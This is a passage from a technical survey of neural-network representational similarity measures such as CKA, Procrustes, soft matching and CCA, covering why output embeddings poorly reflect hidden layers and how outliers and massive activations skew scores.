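Subtracting a similarity from 1 often doesn't produce a true distance, or metric. A metric is zero only between layers we treat as equivalent, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly.

One minus CKA, used as a distance, violates the triangle inequality. Tripling the square's second unit instead of its first gives a tall rectangle, which has a CKA of 0.78 with the square and 0.22 with the wide rectangle. Both rectangles are therefore 0.22 from the square but 0.78 from each other, almost twice the 0.44 that the triangle inequality would allow. A clustering algorithm that groups each rectangle with the square would put two very different layers in the same group. Many clustering and nearest-neighbour methods rely on the triangle inequality to rule this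 out.

The remedy is to use the arccosine of CKA, which is the angle between the two centred Gram matrices when each is treated as one long list of numbers. Angles obey the triangle inequality. The arccosine of 0.78 is 38.7 degrees and that of 0.22 is 77.3 degrees, exactly twice as much, so the square lies halfway between the two rectangles. Taking the arccosine never changes which of two pairs is more similar, but it makes it easier to see how far similarity can fall along a chain of high scores. If A and B have a CKA of 0.9, and so do B and C, the CKA of A and C could be as low as 0.62.

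*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for building similarity measures that are metrics. We choose a set of alignments that preserve the distances between points, where each alignment can be undone and combining any two gives another in the set. The distance or angle between two layers after the best alignment is then a metric. Rotations and reflections give Procrustes, while reorderings of the units give a stricter metric. Whitening both layers before rotating them makes the arccosine of the mean CCA correlation a metric, and partial whitening gives a range of metrics between CCA and Procrustes. Regression doesn't meet these conditions, because its maps can stretch or discard directions.

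Williams and colleagues also measured how often these violations occur. In recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain during a film clip, one minus the Procrustes cosine broke the triangle inequality for 17 of 1,128 pairs of regions, and RSA with Spearman correlation broke it for 14. In a collection of image classifiers of different designs, the Procrustes measure failed for about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs. They had expected more violations when many networks are close together, because a small drop in the cosine then corresponds to a large change in angle. Although violations were rare for the brain regions, the grouping still changed visibly, and the clustering trees from the corrected and uncorrected measures were about 85% similar.

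Metrics also make large surveys easier. Williams and colleagues gave each network about 20 coordinates, chosen so that ordinary distances between networks closely matched the Procrustes angles. Standard regression methods predicted the classifiers' test accuracy moderately well from these coordinates, even using only the first layer, which had the same design in every network.

### The link between Procrustes and Gram matrices

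Procrustes fits a rotation and CKA doesn't, which makes them look like different kinds of measure. Harvey and colleagues proved that the Procrustes distance is also a distance between Gram matrices. If K and L are the centred linear Gram matrices of two layers, the Procrustes distance between the layers equals the Bures distance between K and L, a quantity from quantum information theory:

B(K, L)² = Tr K + Tr L − 2 Tr (K^½ L K^½)^½

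Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and K^½ is the matrix that gives K when multiplied by itself. The first two terms are the total squared activations of the two layers, ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖². In the last term, K^½LK^½ has the same eigenvalues as KL, and the nonzero ones are the squared singular values of XᵀY. The outer square root gives the singular values themselves, and their sum is the nuclear norm in the Procrustes formula. For the square and the rectangle, these eigenvalues are 144 and 16. CKA's numerator is their sum, while the Procrustes numerator is the sum of their square roots, 12 and 4.

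Expressing the Procrustes distance as the Bures distance between Gram matrices makes it easier to compare layers of different widths. The classical definition of Procrustes distance requires equal widths, so researchers had to pad the narrower layer with zeros or reduce the wider one. Gram matrices have the same size whatever the layer's width, and the Bures distance is known to be a metric, so the Procrustes distance is also a metric when the widths differ.

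Despite the theorem, Procrustes and CKA agree only on which layers are identical up to rotation and scale. They use different geometries to measure the differences among other layers. Harvey and colleagues derived bounds that link the two scores and found the bounds loose. If two layers each vary in 100 directions and have a CKA of 0.5, the bounds allow a Procrustes cosine anywhere from 0.07 to 1. In their simulations with random matrices, the scores sometimes differed by a factor of two or three, but these results don't establish how far the scores diverge for trained networks.

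### Matching individual units

CCA, Procrustes and linear CKA all give the rotated square a score of 1, although its units respond to different inputs than the original's units do. To detect this difference, a measure's score has to change when the representation is rotated but not when its units are reordered. If two layers have the same width, we can pair their units one to one and average the correlations of the best pairing, which fast algorithms can find without trying every order. If the widths differ, some units in the wider layer must be matched to the same unit in the narrower one.

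If each unit simply takes its best partner, wide layers look similar to everything. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, give an example with two unrelated three-unit networks and a six-unit network that contains the units of both. Each small network matches the large one perfectly, although the small networks have nothing in common. Their own measure, soft matching, limits how much each unit can be used:

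s(X, Y) = max_P Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Each of the Nₓ units in X distributes a total weight of 1/Nₓ among the units in Y, and each of the N_y units in Y receives a total of 1/N_y. Pᵢⱼ is the weight that goes from xᵢ to yⱼ. In the example, each small network now scores 0.5 against the large one. A related formula that uses squared distances between the units' activations instead of correlations gives a true metric.

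The rotated square scores 0.71 because every unit in it is an equal mix of two original units. The rectangle scores 1 because correlation ignores the scale of each unit. A unit's weight in soft matching does not depend on its variance, so a nearly silent unit counts as much as a very active one. If we replace the square's first unit with nine copies, the score falls to 0.6. The copies have a total weight of nine-tenths, but the original unit has a weight of only one-half, so the remaining four-tenths must be matched to the unrelated unit.

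### Whether to ignore rotation

The main argument against ignoring rotation is that networks do not treat all directions alike. Many layers replace negative values with 0 separately for each unit, and Khosla and Williams suggest that this may favour some sets of axes over others. For example, among the switch networks, network C (the rotated copy of A) has a unit that responds with the difference between A's two units, so its response must be negative for one input. A layer that replaces negative values with 0 could not produce that response.

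Khosla and Williams tested whether trained networks share axes by comparing pairs of image classifiers while gradually rotating one network's activations towards a random orientation. Soft matching scores fell steadily, whereas they would have stayed the same on average if the axes were arbitrary. This happened for networks with different random starts, designs and training images, in both early and late layers. CKA would have stayed constant throughout the rotation, so it cannot show whether networks share axes.

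Khosla and Williams also compared four image networks with human brain scans. Regression gave similar scores across the networks and across brain regions, while soft matching gave higher scores to convolutional networks than to Transformers, and to the brain's object-recognition pathway than to two other visual pathways. They point out that the soft-matching results fit expectations, but this is weak support for the measure because such comparisons are supposed to test those expectations. Each measurement in a brain scan also pools many neurons, so the matching was not between individual cells.

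Measures that ignore rotation discard even more information in convolutional layers, which apply the same filters at every position in an image. Researchers often treat each combination of filter and position as a separate unit, so a rotation can mix positions. Williams and colleagues show that such a measure may then treat coherent images and images with scrambled pixels as equivalent. Their alternative allows rotations among filters but keeps positions fixed.

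One reason to ignore rotation is that the next layer's weights can undo any rotation of its inputs. Kornblith and colleagues add that if those weights are initialized from a random distribution with no preferred direction, inserting a fixed rotation doesn't change the range of likely training paths. Khosla and Williams's argument is compatible with this because it concerns the step that produces the activations, which can favour certain axes even if the next layer's weights do not.

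There is also evidence that useful information is spread over many units. Raghu and colleagues kept only the 20 best SVCCA directions in one layer of an image classifier, and accuracy fell when they then restricted those directions to the 100 most relevant neurons. So each direction drew on at least five neurons on average. A unit-by-unit comparison would rate two networks as less similar if they spread the same information differently, even if a linear readout could recover it equally well from both.

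Language models seem to fall between the two positions. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that their individual axes carry information that rotation-invariant measures miss, but that some rotations align the models better than the original axes do. Soft matching is therefore the more relevant test for claims about what single units represent. If the claim is instead about what later layers could read out, a low soft matching score may reflect only a different choice of axes.

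## Why output embeddings are a poor stand-in for internal layers

The output embedding is often the easiest layer to obtain and compare. Some models are available only as an online service that returns one vector per text, and even with full access to a model, storing one vector per input takes far less space than storing every layer. But agreement between two models' output embeddings doesn't establish that their internal layers agree, because identical outputs can come from almost unrelated hidden layers, as in the switch networks. Some theorems limit how much the hidden layers can differ when the outputs match, but they rest on conditions that many networks don't meet. Even when those conditions hold, the theorems don't guarantee a high CKA.

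### How a network's activity becomes one vector

A language model's hidden layer holds one vector for each token. For a text of 200 tokens, a layer of 4,096 units contains 819,200 numbers, while an output embedding of the same width contains 4,096. Producing the embedding usually involves choosing a layer, pooling its token vectors and sometimes normalising the result.

An output embedding leaves out whatever earlier layers represent but later layers don't pass on. If the embedding consists of a classifier's scores for ten classes, it has at most ten dimensions, however wide the previous layer is. Converting the scores to probabilities removes one more dimension, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

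Pooling reduces a text's token vectors to a single vector, typically by averaging them or by keeping only the last one. Averaging discards the vectors' spread, so a text with tokens at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) gets the same average as a text with both tokens at the origin. Keeping only the last vector discards any information at other positions that the network has not already copied to the last position.

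Normalisation divides each vector by its own length, so only its direction remains. Unlike the normalisation within CKA, this changes the relative distances between inputs. Suppose four inputs lie at (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). After normalisation they occupy only two points, and the CKA between the embeddings before and after normalisation is 0.90.

### What the training objective leaves open

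Training adjusts a network to reduce an error calculated from its outputs. Hidden layers affect this error only through the outputs, so different hidden layers can give the same error if later layers compensate for the difference. For example, a linear network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 2,000 weights in its two matrices, but its outputs for a given input depend only on the product of those matrices, which has 100 entries. Even if the task determines all 100 entries, the hidden layer can still vary a great deal.

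A small example shows how far apart the hidden layers can be. Network A has two hidden units that are uncorrelated across the test inputs and have a variance of 1 each. Its two outputs simply copy them. Network B has the same two units and the same outputs, plus a third unit that is uncorrelated with the others, has a variance of 100 and has no outgoing weight. The outputs of A and B are identical, so their CKA is 1. For the hidden layers, we can use the principal-component form of CKA, with variances in place of the Gram eigenvalues because the common factor cancels. The third unit matches nothing in A, which gives:

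CKA = (1 × 1 + 1 × 1) / √((1² + 1²) × (1² + 1² + 100²)) = 2 / 141.4 = 0.014

The score depends heavily on how active the idle unit is:

| Variance of B's third unit | CKA of outputs | CKA of hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.014 |

The two hidden layers have different geometries, because the distances between inputs in B depend almost entirely on a unit that has no effect on the output and so can't be detected from it. This difference is not just an artifact of CKA, since regression from A's units explains only 2% of B's variance and the Procrustes cosine is 0.14. B does contain everything that A does, which is why mean CCA between the layers is 1 and regression predicts A's units perfectly from B's.

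### Linear networks that compute the same function

Braun and colleagues, who call such idle units "nuisance neurons", worked out exactly how much freedom the hidden layer has in a two-layer linear network, which turns an input x into hidden activity W₁x and then into an output W₂W₁x. They described every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible training error, then asked whether a further requirement would determine the hidden layer's similarity table. In the table below, X holds the training inputs, one per column.

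| What the weights minimise, besides the error | Does the training data determine the hidden similarity table? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the overall function | No |
| ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², hidden activity and readout weights | Yes |
| ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², all weights | Yes |

Outputs are the best stand-in for a hidden layer when networks minimise hidden activity and readout weights. The hidden layer's Gram matrix is then the square root of the outputs' Gram matrix, so two such networks with the same outputs have a hidden CKA of 1. Minimising all the weights also gives a unique hidden Gram matrix, but usually a different one. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different hidden geometries if one minimises hidden activity and readout weights and the other minimises all its weights.

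Braun and colleagues then simulated networks whose weights drifted at random while their outputs on the training data stayed the same. RSA scores stayed constant when the data determined the similarity table, but otherwise fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks that computed the same function. Regression scores also depended more on which kind of solution the networks had than on whether they computed the same function. A linear readout fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon stopped working.

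If real networks tend to have orderly hidden layers, something must favour them. In these linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights does, while good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. Suitably scaled weight noise adds a penalty proportional to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², and minimising this quantity makes the outputs determine the hidden geometry. In network B, for example, the third unit's activation typically differs from the average by about 10, so noise that moves its outgoing weight from 0 to 0.01 shifts the output by about 0.1. The same noise on one of the other units shifts the output by about 0.01. Input noise has no such effect because the third unit's outgoing weight stays at 0, so noise reaching that unit doesn't affect the output.

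The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Braun and colleagues took networks trained from eight random initialisations and added idle units, duplicated existing units or rescaled units, without changing the function each network computed. Test error stayed the same without noise, but when they added noise to the weights, it rose faster than in the original networks. The error rose less in networks with duplicated units, because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

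These results show which hidden layers are possible and which are robust, but not which ones ordinary training produces. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gives some evidence on that. It took 20 pairs of networks with different training histories and trained both members of each pair in the same way for another 10,000 updates. Their average accuracies ended up at 98.6% and 98.5%, but a score for how much the hidden layers still depended on their earlier training averaged 0.15, where 0 would mean no trace remained. It is hard to judge how large this effect is, and the networks' outputs were not identical either, since they still disagreed on 2.7% of individual predictions. But these differences came from training, whereas Braun and colleagues built theirs in by hand.

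### Matching pictures, different hidden units

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear visual example of different internals behind the same output. Its networks take a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and output the pixel's colour. Running a network on every pixel produces a picture that shows the network's entire behaviour. Each hidden unit also produces its own picture.

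One of these networks, which produces an image of a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred networks over many generations by picking the images they liked, without a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues converted it to a standard layered design that performs the same computation. They then gave a network of that design random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull. The two networks' final images look the same, and because the networks share a design, the evolved solution was among those that training could have reached.

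In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patchworks, and the symmetry appears only in the output. Changing one weight of the evolved network can make the mouth wider or close one eye, while changing a weight of the trained one distorts the skull. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organisation a unified factored representation, because the network represents each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation.

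In the earlier example of the switch and the lamp, a broken bulb would reveal the difference between the networks. Here there are essentially no untested inputs, so comparing outputs cannot reveal the difference, but comparing hidden layers probably could. A layer that responds symmetrically maps each pixel and its mirror image to the same point, while an asymmetric layer maps them to different points, so the two similarity tables differ.

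Kumar and colleagues did not calculate any similarity scores, and their main evidence is visual and covers three images (the skull, a butterfly and an apple). They found that redrawing the trained network's layers in terms of principal components helped only slightly, and that changing random combinations of weights still distorted the picture. This suggests that the network is not simply well organised along directions other than its individual units. The disorganisation also doesn't seem to come from the networks' use of unusual functions such as sines, because training more conventional networks gave similarly disorganised units.

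It is much less certain whether large models have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right. It may have learned one general way of adding, or enough special cases to cover both questions, and we can't tell which from correct answers alone. The difference could matter later, since *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that internal organisation affects which new behaviour a network can reach as well as what it does now.

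### When identical outputs determine the last hidden layer

There is a good mathematical case for output embeddings if they come from the layer just before the final scores. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered models that assign probabilities to possible answers y in this way:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here f(x) is the activity of the last hidden layer, g(y) is the list of output weights for answer y, and the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Many classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2, where the answers are possible next tokens.

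To prove this, we divide the probability of answer a by that of answer b. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking the logarithm leaves (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x). Two models that assign the same probabilities must give the same value for every pair of answers. If the last hidden layer has M units, we choose M pairs whose weight differences are linearly independent, which gives enough linear equations to solve for f(x). The two models' last hidden layers must then be invertible linear maps of each other, with the same map for every input. This property is called linear identifiability.

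The diversity condition, which requires M independent differences, can be met only if there are at least M + 1 possible answers. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, which is more than enough. A ten-class image classifier meets the condition only if its last hidden layer has nine units or fewer. In the 64-unit layer that Kornblith and colleagues examined, ten classes leave at least 55 directions that the outputs don't determine, which fits their finding that different networks shared only about ten dimensions there. Network B also fails the condition, because its third unit has no outgoing weights and so drops out of every equation.

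When the theorem applies, it guarantees a mean CCA of 1 but not a high CKA. Two networks could have the wide and tall rectangles from the earlier sections as their last hidden layers and produce identical outputs, even though the CKA of those layers is only 0.22.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves a theorem about all the hidden layers, not just the last, in networks whose units replace negative values with 0. For most choices of weights, the function a network computes determines its hidden layers, up to reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. This rules out most hidden differences between networks that compute exactly the same function, but their units can still differ in scale, as in the wide and tall rectangles. The theorem also excludes special cases such as networks with idle units. It is therefore more useful for soft matching,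 which ignores the order and scale of units, than for CKA.

### When the outputs are only close

Separately trained networks almost never assign exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked whether networks with nearly equal probabilities also have nearly equivalent layers. Whether they do depends on how we measure the gap between the probabilities.

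The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the differences in log-probability, weighting each answer by its probability. Suppose two models are almost certain that a picture shows a cat. One gives "spaceship" a probability of one in a million and "chair" one in a billion, and the other gives the reverse. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.000007. But the proof relies on ratios of probabilities, and the ratio of "spaceship" to "chair" is 1,000 in one model and 1/1,000 in the other. Two models can therefore differ only slightly in the probabilities they give very unlikely answers and still differ greatly in the hidden layer.

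Nielsen and colleagues proved this by constructing pairs of models that arrange the groups of inputs differently. As the output weights grow, both models assign higher probability to the same answers and the KL divergence shrinks, but the hidden layers don't change. In their calculation, multiplying the weights by six reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mean CCA never exceeded 0.001.

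They also looked for the effect in trained image classifiers whose last hidden layer had only two units. In one network, the pictures of trucks lay between those of automobiles and ships, and in another between those of automobiles and horses. The networks had similar test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean CCA was 0.55, so equally good networks can arrange the same classes differently. Their outputs were not nearly identical, though, because the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. Two units also leave little room for ten classes, so the problem may be weaker in wider layers.

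To get a positive result, Nielsen and colleagues defined a stricter distance based on how log-probabilities vary, without giving unlikely answers less weight. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the last hidden layers is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of units in the layer. This bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.0005 for a layer of 1,000 units. The two image classifiers had a distance of about 1.55, far above the threshold of 0.25 for a layer of two units. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) derives a related bound from the distance between the models' logits, the scores before conversion to probabilities. This bound becomes loose when the output barely depends on some direction of the hidden layer, as it would if B's third unit had a tiny outgoing weight instead of none.

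Larger models may come closer to meeting the theorems' conditions. On a small artificial task, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks had more similar outputs and last hidden layers. Roeder and colleagues trained networks to match the top and bottom halves of images, and the correlation between the networks' learned representations rose with the amount of data and the number of hidden units.

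### Scale and cosine similarity

Many applications compare output embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that cosine similarity can be arbitrary even when a model's predictions are not. They studied recommender systems that give each user and item a vector and predict a user's interest from the dot product. If we triple the first coordinate of every item and divide the first coordinate of every user by three, the predictions stay the same. But two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) move to (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.8. Dividing the items' first coordinate by three instead, and tripling the users', would give −0.8.

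Whether each coordinate of the embeddings can be rescaled freely depends on how training penalizes large values. Steck and colleagues compared two common penalties, which have the same form as two of the requirements in Braun and colleagues' analysis. The first, a penalty on the product of the two embedding matrices, leaves the scale of each coordinate free. One permitted choice of scale gives every pair of different items a similarity of 0. The second penalizes the user vectors and the item vectors separately, which fixes the scale. Earlier experiments found that the first penalty predicted new data better, so there is a practical reason to use it. Even a unique scale need not be meaningful, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether it gives the best measure of similarity.

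*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from training with dot products and then measuring angles. Constraining every embedding to length 1 during training, with a suitable objective, prevents the rescaling. Normalising the vectors after ordinary dot-product training does not solve the problem, because the angles have already changed. Steck and colleagues also suggest training with cosine similarity, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

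CKA has the same weakness on such embeddings. If four items form the square in one recommender and the rectangle in another, the two recommenders can make identical predictions even though the CKA between their item embeddings is 0.78. Normalising each item's vector doesn't change that score, because all four points in each shape are equally far from the origin. Steck and colleagues prove their results only for linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems because different layers may have different penalties.

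### Middle layers of language models

Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and used SVCCA to compare every pair of models at the last hidden layer and at three earlier ones. The last layers were much more strongly correlated than the earlier ones. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last hidden layer, but it also means that a researcher who had only the last layers would have overestimated how similar the models' internal representations were.

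Output embeddings can also understate the similarity of internal layers. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which multilingual models' representations of different languages became more correlated until about three-quarters of the way through the network, then less so. For models of a single language, the correlation between embeddings dropped in the final layer. A plausible explanation is that the last layer has to prepare a prediction of the next token. The GPT-2 models all predict the same tokens, which would make their last layers more similar, while different languages require different tokens, which would make their representations less similar.

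Last layers also contain less of the information that other tasks need. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested text embeddings from every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports an advantage of at least 2% in three models. Picking the best of many layers after seeing the results exaggerates the advantage somewhat, but chance is unlikely to explain why the best layer is so often near the middle in models of different designs.

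Skean and colleagues attribute the decline to the last layer being specialised for the training objective. They also measured how evenly the variance within a text is spread over the Gram eigenvalues. In Pythia, which predicts the next token, the variance was concentrated in far fewer directions in the middle layers. BERT, which sees the whole text at once, did not show this pattern. Mamba, which processes text in order but has a different design from Pythia, changed less with depth than Pythia did. Comparing only the last layers of these models would miss these differences.

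Most of the image models tested did not follow this pattern. In four vision Transformers, accuracy increased steadily towards the last layer. The exception was AIM, which performed best at its intermediate layers. AIM predicts the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token. The last layer may therefore be a reasonable source of features for some image models, but its usefulness does not make it a substitute for measuring the earlier layers.

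## How a few strong directions or outliers can decide the score

Even when we compare hidden layers directly, CKA can depend on a small part of each one. Its principal-component form weights each pair of components by the product of their Gram eigenvalues, so one strong direction can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose two layers have eleven components each. One component, with a Gram eigenvalue of 100, is the same in both layers. The other ten have an eigenvalue of 5 each and are uncorrelated with everything in the other layer. These private components hold 50 of the total of 150, so a third of each layer's variance is unrelated to the other layer. Only the shared component adds to the numerator:

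CKA = 100² / (100² + 10 × 5²) = 10,000 / 10,250 = 0.98

Suppose two layers each have one component with variance 20 and ten with variance 1. If only the large component matches and the small ones are uncorrelated between the layers, linear CKA is 0.98. The small components hold a third of each layer's variance, but CKA squares the eigenvalues, which reduces their share of the denominator to 2.4%. If instead the ten small components match and the large one doesn't, CKA is 0.02, although the layers agree on ten of eleven directions.

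The next table keeps the ten private components and varies the strength of the shared one.

| Eigenvalue of the shared component | Share of variance in common | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.29 |
| 20 | 29% | 0.62 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 67% | 0.98 |

The regression score and the Procrustes cosine both equal the share of variance that the two layers have in common, while mean CCA is 0.09 in every row. Two layers can therefore have a CKA of 0.91 even when half of the variance in each has no counterpart in the other.

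Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity score against a target dataset. The noise matched the target's strongest component first. When they maximised CKA, it matched the second component only at very high scores, but when they maximised a Procrustes score, it did so much earlier. They also used recordings from monkeys' brains as targets and tested whether a decoder could extract task information from the adjusted noise, such as whether the animal was attending to colour or motion. For one set of recordings, the decoder did worse on the noise than on the real data even when CKA was close to 1. These results show that two datasets can have a high CKA score despite such differences, but because the noise was tuned to raise the score, they don't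 show how often this happens with trained networks.

### Moving a subset of the inputs

A strong direction doesn't have to come from a feature that varies across all the inputs. A few inputs that lie far from the rest also produce one. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens if we copy a layer and move some of the copy's points a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

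ρ / (1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² × √D

Here ρ is the fraction of points in one of the two groups (moved or unmoved), and m is that group's average position in the centred original. E‖x‖² is the average squared distance of all points from the centre. D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which estimates how many directions the layer effectively uses. In the example with eleven components, D is only 2.2.

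The formula follows from the principal-component form. Once the points have moved far enough, nearly all of the copy's variance lies along one component, and that component only separates the moved points from the rest. CKA then depends on how well the original layer separated those two groups. If we move corners a and b of the square far away together, CKA falls to 0.71, the same limit as for the stretched rectangle. Moving a alone gives 0.47. Moving the opposite corners a and d gives 0, because the two groups have the same average position in the original. The direction of the move makes no difference in the limit, and the move has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are orthogonal to it.

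With a single outlier among 10,000 inputs, ρ / (1 − ρ) is about 0.0001, so the limit is close to 0. But if D is 25, that input must move about 45 times the typical distance from the centre before CKA falls to 0.71, and about 100 times that distance before it falls to 0.20. If a tenth of the inputs move together, they only need to move 1.5 times the typical distance to create a component as strong as the one from a single outlier at 45 times.

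Davari and colleagues tested this first on artificial data, with 10,000 points in each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions. Moving one cube away from the other left the arrangement within each cube unchanged, but CKA soon fell below 0.2. RBF CKA also fell, except at a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance. They then moved the points for one class in the last hidden layer of an image classifier, in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier sorted more than 90% of the images correctly before and after the move. Moving a single image out of 10,000 also lowered the score, but the image had to move much farther.

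In another experiment they retrained a whole network to change its scores. The training had two goals: to keep the original network's outputs, and to push the CKA between every pair of its layers towards a chosen target. Accuracy on test images hardly changed:

| Target for the scores between layers | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
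| High between first and last layers | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| High between all layers | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Low between all layers | 85.4% | 84.3% |

Researchers could make the grid of CKA scores look like a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network with high scores throughout the grid, a set of points from one class had moved away from all the other points in the last hidden layer. This shift emerged during training without the researchers specifying it.

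The retrained network is unlikely to behave very differently from the original, because it was also trained to copy the original's outputs. Equal accuracy alone would not guarantee this, since two networks can get the same number of images right and disagree about which ones. A better objection to the experiment is that ordinary training does not optimise a network's CKA scores. Davari and colleagues accept that some of these changes may not occur in many applications, and say that they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general. They worry most about comparisons where nobody controlled the training, such as those between models downloaded from the internet. Dominant directions do arise without tampering. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traces the high scores among many layers of very large image networks to the layers' first principal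 components.

Davari and colleagues also found high CKA scores among the early layers of three networks they had not manipulated: one trained to classify images, one that had memorised random labels, and one untrained. Linear readouts from those layers were not equally useful, so the high CKA did not mean that the networks had learned equally good features.

### Why some features take up more variance

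High-variance features dominate CKA, but a feature's share of the variance does not necessarily reflect how much the network relies on it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The networks learned to report both perfectly, even for new combinations of inputs, using a separate output for each feature that read from the last hidden layer. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard feature only about 5%, according to a later discussion in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

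Suppose the easy and hard features each occupy one direction, and the other 45% of the variance is spread evenly over 45 more. Replacing the hard feature with an unrelated one lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.99, although the network can no longer do half of its task. Two such layers that share only the easy feature still score 0.97.

One cause of the imbalance is that the networks learned the easy feature almost at once, and its variance kept growing while they learned the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The other cause is that networks can compute a hard feature in more ways, just as switch networks A and B compute exclusive-or through different intermediate steps. A network may represent these steps more strongly than the final answer. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first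 and also counted the variance due to every combination of its inputs.

The variance a feature took up also depended on details that have little to do with its importance. A feature present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. In Transformers trained to report several features in sequence, those reported earlier tended to take up more. The bias does not always favour simple features, so it is hard to correct for. Some image networks represented colour most strongly, while networks with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, favoured shape even though they learned it more slowly. Training with the Adam algorithm while randomly switching off units also produced a slight bias towards hard features by the end.

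The imbalance distorted comparisons between networks. Using RSA with Euclidean distances, Lampinen and colleagues found that two networks trained only on hard features could look less similar to each other than each did to a network trained only on easy features. Cosine distances gave similar results. They didn't report CKA scores, but linear CKA also depends on the distances between the inputs' representations, so it should have the same problem.

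The 2025 discussion argues that a model could match a brain as well as another brain does without computing a hard feature that both brains compute. The two brains might compute that feature in incompatible ways, which would lower their agreement, and neuroscientists often treat this agreement as the best score a model could reach. In the experiments, networks trained on easy tasks similarly matched the hard-task networks better than the hard-task networks matched one another. It is unknown whether brains favour easy features in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that brains probably learn by other rules and have to save energy, which may shift their biases.

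### Very large activations in language models

In Transformers, a strong direction can be a single unit. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured how much each unit contributed to the cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens in four language models with 768 units per layer, including BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2's last layer, three units contributed 97% of the average similarity. In two layers of another model, XLNet, one unit contributed more than 99%. Removing one unit from BERT's eleventh layer left similarities between tokens that explained only 5% of the variation in the original ones. Euclidean distance led to similar conclusions.

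Outlier units have an unusual average and an unusually large spread. One unit in XLNet had an average activation of 180, while the others averaged close to 0. CKA removes the average when it centres the columns, but the spread remains. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, one to three units still dominated cosine similarity after Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted the averages. These units responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text, which reveals little about what the text means.

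Later work calls the most extreme cases massive activations. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical activation, occur at a single token position and barely change from one text to another. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that they stay in the same units across many layers and shrink in the last ones. If each row of the representation matrix is a token, massive activations can dominate the variance even though they barely change between texts, because the few tokens that have them lie far from all the others. These tokens form a displaced subset like the one in Davari and colleagues' theorem, but here the displacement occurs in both models, so it raises CKA instead of lowering it.

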